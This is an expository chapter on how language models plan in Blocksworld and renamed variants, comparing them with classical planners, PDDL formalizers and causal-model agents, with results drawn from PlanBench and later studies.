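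## Plans: renamed actions and checked consequences

Each step in a plan relies on a forecast of what the earlier steps will have changed. In a planning problem with complete rules, a program can check each of these forecasts, which is rarely possible for forecasts about prices or policies.

### Three blocks and a checker

Suppose a red block sits on a blue block, with a yellow block beside them on the table. The goal is to have the blue block on the red one. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and has four actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

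| Action | Preconditions | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | It is on the table, nothing is on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds it |
| Put down a block | The hand holds it | It is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack one block on another | The hand holds the first, and nothing is on the second | The first is on the second, and the hand is empty |
| Unstack one block from another | The first is on the second, nothing is on the first, and the hand is empty | The hand holds the first, and nothing is on the second |

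A model might answer, "Take the red block off the blue one, pick up the blue one, and place it on the red one." This plan sounds right, but it fails at the second step because the hand is still holding the red block. A valid plan puts the red block on the table first.

A checking program finds this mistake by keeping a list of everything that is true. Before each action, it looks for the preconditions on the list, and if they are all there, it updates the list with the action's effects. Facts that the action doesn't affect stay the same, so the yellow block remains on the table throughout. After the last action, the program compares the list with the goal. It can check every consequence because the rules state every effect, and nothing else can happen in this world.

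Each action is an intervention, so planning belongs to the second level of Pearl's ladder. A model could predict the effect of every action correctly and still fail to find a plan, because it also has to choose among sequences of actions. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are over a million sequences, while checking a plan requires following only one.

### Mystery Blocksworld

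The block puzzle, Blocksworld, has a long history in planning research, so a model may have seen many solutions. Renaming the actions makes those solutions less helpful. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems into an international planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any kind of problem.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests. In their Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The prompt still gives all the rules, so the problem is the same for a conventional planning program.

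Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 with ordinary names, one with the misleading names and none with random strings. The researchers concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since changing the names should not affect reasoning. They also used a checking program called VAL to point out the errors in failed plans, and let GPT-4 try again up to 15 times. With this feedback, it solved 41 of 50 problems with ordinary names but only 5 of 50 with misleading names.

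People might struggle with the new names too. In the same study, 39 of 50 people solved an ordinary problem, but none of them tried a renamed one. A person told to "feast" one object from another that it "craves" would probably make more mistakes, though it seems unlikely that almost everyone would fail.

Some early failures were clear cases of premise drift. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a language model that was trained specifically for planning but solved none of its renamed Blocksworld problems. It tended to write the ordinary Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones, even when the prompt supplied the first step.

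Reasoning models did much better. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random strings. If misleading names interfered with reasoning more than meaningless ones, we would expect a lower score with misleading names than with random strings. But the misleading version was already public and could have been in the training data, and the random version used a different prompt format.

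### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as running a lift, delivering packages and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. The latest version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

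| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

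Classical planners search through possible actions and treat names as arbitrary labels, so renaming doesn't affect them. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 planning competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, while the language models used far more computing power.

Like GPT-4, GPT-4.1 solved far fewer problems when they were renamed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's performance on the ordinary tasks varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches, where the best classical planner solved 31, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

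Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Familiar names therefore still reduced the amount of reasoning it needed, but longer reasoning could mostly make up for their absence. A model that only matched familiar phrases would have gained little from reasoning longer.

GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps for the lift. The model is very unlikely to have reproduced it from memory, since the task was new and a single unmet precondition would have made the plan invalid. But a long plan doesn't always require much search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, which works for any starting arrangement.

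In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also consistently identified four of the renamed domains from their structure (Blocksworld, Sokoban, package delivery and a floor-painting puzzle). It never identified the other four. It may have used solutions it had seen before, but this can't explain most of its success. Renaming lowered its total from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If its success depended on identifying the domain, its total should have dropped much more in the domains it didn't identify.

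### Hard problems and hard names

A planning problem can be hard because it needs many steps or because its names are hard to interpret. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) separates these causes by replacing more and more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems, without changing the shortest possible plan for each. Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, solved 27 with ordinary names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or had unmet preconditions.

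They also tested ways to estimate how many steps a problem needs without solving it. The best was a decades-old method that ignores any effect that makes a fact false. Under this simplification, the faulty plan for the red and blue blocks would work, because the hand would still count as empty while holding the red block. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan.

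Even a perfect estimate of this kind can't show when to trust a language model, because the estimate stays the same when the names change. On package-delivery problems, Qwen's success rate was close to zero even for the shortest plans.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, searched for the names most likely to make a planner fail. They trained a small language model to invent vocabularies and rewarded it when DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to find a valid plan. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows the success rates of two reasoning models from 2025 that had to write the whole plan at once.

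| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Damaging names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Walk to an object | o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

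The last column shows a worst case, because the researchers chose those names because they hurt performance. Random words are a better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar names in general. In Blocksworld, the damaging names hurt o4-mini only slightly more than random words did.

With the damaging names, DeepSeek-R1 often did better when it received the result of each action before choosing the next. Its success rate rose from 0.29 to 0.92 on walking to an object and from 0.14 to 0.53 on unlocking the door, but fell from 0.33 to 0.16 in Blocksworld.

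### Translating the names back

Obadinma and Zhu then asked the models to work out from the rules what each strange name stood for, rewrote the problems with the models' guesses, and had the models plan again. When the task was walking to an object, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0.60 to 0.98. In Blocksworld, where the models recovered only about half of the meanings, o4-mini's rate rose from 0.40 to 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.33 to 0.55.

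Translating the action names back requires reasoning. To discover that "attack" means picking something up, a model has to notice that the action needs an empty hand and leaves the hand full, information that ordinary text about attacks doesn't contain. But once the model has restored the familiar name, it can draw on everything it has read about picking things up, and the higher scores suggest that it did.

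People also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. This is sound whenever the two problems have the same structure, as a renamed problem and its original always do. Because renaming changes only the labels and not how the world works, it controls for memorization but doesn't introduce a counterfactual premise.

If the rules themselves change, an action may have no exact familiar equivalent. Suppose the hand could pick up a block only if another block was on top of it. "Pick up" would still be the closest familiar name, but the usual plans would fail. Combining new names with changes like this would show whether a model still follows the stated rules after it has translated the names into familiar ones.

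Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older model, the translation key to Mystery Blocksworld in the prompt, but it still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% under the ordinary names. GPT-4 had to translate and plan at the same time, whereas Obadinma and Zhu gave their models a fully rewritten problem.

### Writing the problem for a solver

A language model can also act as a formalizer, writing the problem in a formal language and leaving the planning to a solver. The language is usually PDDL, which describes objects, actions, preconditions, effects and goals. Translating a goal on its own is fairly easy for recent models. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that all six models they tested were right more than 92% of the time on goals written by video game testers.

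Translating the whole problem is harder. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write plans with models that write formal problems, and added a one-sentence constraint to each task. Some constraints work like a counterfactual premise. In the three-block example, supposing that all the blocks start on the table shortens the plan from four steps to two. If the blocks may never be stacked, no plan exists.

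The table gives the percentage of correct plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, first without a constraint and then with one. In the last column, the model wrote the problem without the constraint, then edited it to add the constraint, and could try up to three times to fix errors in the code.

| Model | Writes the plan | Writes PDDL | Writes PDDL, then edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 60 | 97 → 76 |
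| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 69 → 40 | 75 → 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 92 → 48 | 65 → 39 | 66 → 44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 16 → 16 | 27 → 24 |

The solver works out consequences exactly, so when a formalizer fails, the mistake is usually in how the model stated the problem. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell about as much when it worked as a formalizer as when it wrote plans itself, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in understanding the new condition and expressing it correctly. Handling the constraint in a separate edit raised Gemini's score from 60 to 74 by itself, and fixing code errors added only 2 points.

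Some constraints are also open to interpretation. One requires the yellow block to move "immediately after" the red one. In the expected plan, lifting a block and putting it down together count as one "move", so a model that treated each action as a move would fail.

Strange names can lower scores even when a model only writes the problem in formal terms and a solver finds the plan. Huang and colleagues found that models used this way, called formalizers, held up when labels such as "action3" replaced the names, while models that wrote the plans themselves did far worse. But adding a constraint to the renamed problems cut the formalizers' scores by two-thirds or more. In Obadinma and Zhu's Blocksworld tests, random words alone lowered DeepSeek-R1's success with a formalizing method from 0.72 to 0.36. A solver ignores what names mean, so the errors probably arise while the model writes the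 problem.

### Agents that act through linked services

An agent is a language model that acts through software, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems. It rarely has a complete list of its actions' preconditions and effects, so it may have to learn them from records of earlier actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) examines how such learning can go wrong.

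Suppose a shop's staff usually update the payment details of orders that are already in stock. The records will show that a payment update usually comes before a shipment. An agent that updates the payment for an out-of-stock order and expects it to ship has made the barometer mistake, because stock influences both the updates and the shipments. In the simplest linear case, a predictor that learns perfectly from the records still has this much extra squared error:

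extra error = (γ × m)²

Here γ is how strongly the hidden factor (stock) affects the outcome, and m is the difference between the factor's average when the action appears in the records and its average when the agent chooses the action independently. More records of the same kind don't reduce the error. In simulations, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the average squared error of a record-based predictor from 0.043 to 16.3, while a predictor with the true causal structure stayed near 0.04.

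Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, looks for links between services by recording which changes follow the agent's actions. Before each new action, it checks the prerequisites and predicts the effects. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the result. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed.

| Tasks | No prediction model | Predicts from sequences | Given the true causal structure | CausalCompose |
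|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 38.1 | 33.3 | 52.4 | 54.9 |
| Airline assistant | 18.2 | 33.3 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Household chores (simulated) | 41.8 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

CausalCompose did best on all three, but its causal knowledge may not be the main reason. Agents with the true causal structure did worse than CausalCompose on all three, and on the airline tasks they also did worse than agents that predicted from sequences. In another test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% without changing the causal structure. Reminders and checks before each action could therefore account for much of the improvement. Song and Cai do not name the language model behind the agents. They present most of these comparisons as diagnostic tests, not precise rankings.

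The method's guarantee of finding the right links is also limited. If an action occurs with probability q on each trial, and the method detects its effect with probability r, the chance of missing a real link after N trials is (1 − qr)ᴺ. With q = 0.5, r = 0.4 and 20 trials, that is about 1%. But the guarantee doesn't cover false links, and in the formal analysis a single confirmed response is enough to keep a link. An agent also chooses its actions in response to what it observes, so its records don't come from a randomized experiment.

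### Which plans a program can check

Executing a plan can settle whether it works if the rules are complete or if someone can safely try the plan on a copy of the system. Puzzles, many computer programs and software services like those in CTE-Bench meet at least one of these conditions. For a delivery company or a robot, the check is reliable only if the description of the world is accurate. VAL would accept a route over a bridge that closed yesterday if nobody had updated the map.

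Plans for social events are harder to check because they rarely come with a list of rules. Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two parts, which are knowing what actions are available and what they do, and putting those actions in an order that works. They argue that a wedding plan mostly tests knowledge of the actions, and that readers tend to accept a plausible plan even if nobody could carry it out as written.

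A political plan also depends on how people will react. Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic by charging drivers. Someone could write the plan in PDDL, with council approval as a precondition and more bus journeys as an effect. A checker would confirm that the plan works, but only because its author had assumed the effect. A plan to reduce late pickups at Israeli daycares by fining parents would have passed the same check, although the fines increased late pickups.

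A program can still check parts of such a plan, such as whether the costs fit the budget, whether the dates conflict and whether each legal step comes before the steps that depend on it. Writing down every assumed effect also shows which assumptions need evidence, and the city could test some of them by charging drivers in a few districts first. Simulated worlds such as those in ForecastBench-Sim allow complete trials, but only under the rules their designers chose.

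Asking a model to plan for an impossible goal is especially risky when nobody can run the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems that had no solution. It recognized 27 as impossible but wrote full plans for 54. A checker rejects all of those plans immediately, but a fluent plan for an unattainable political goal could persuade people for years.
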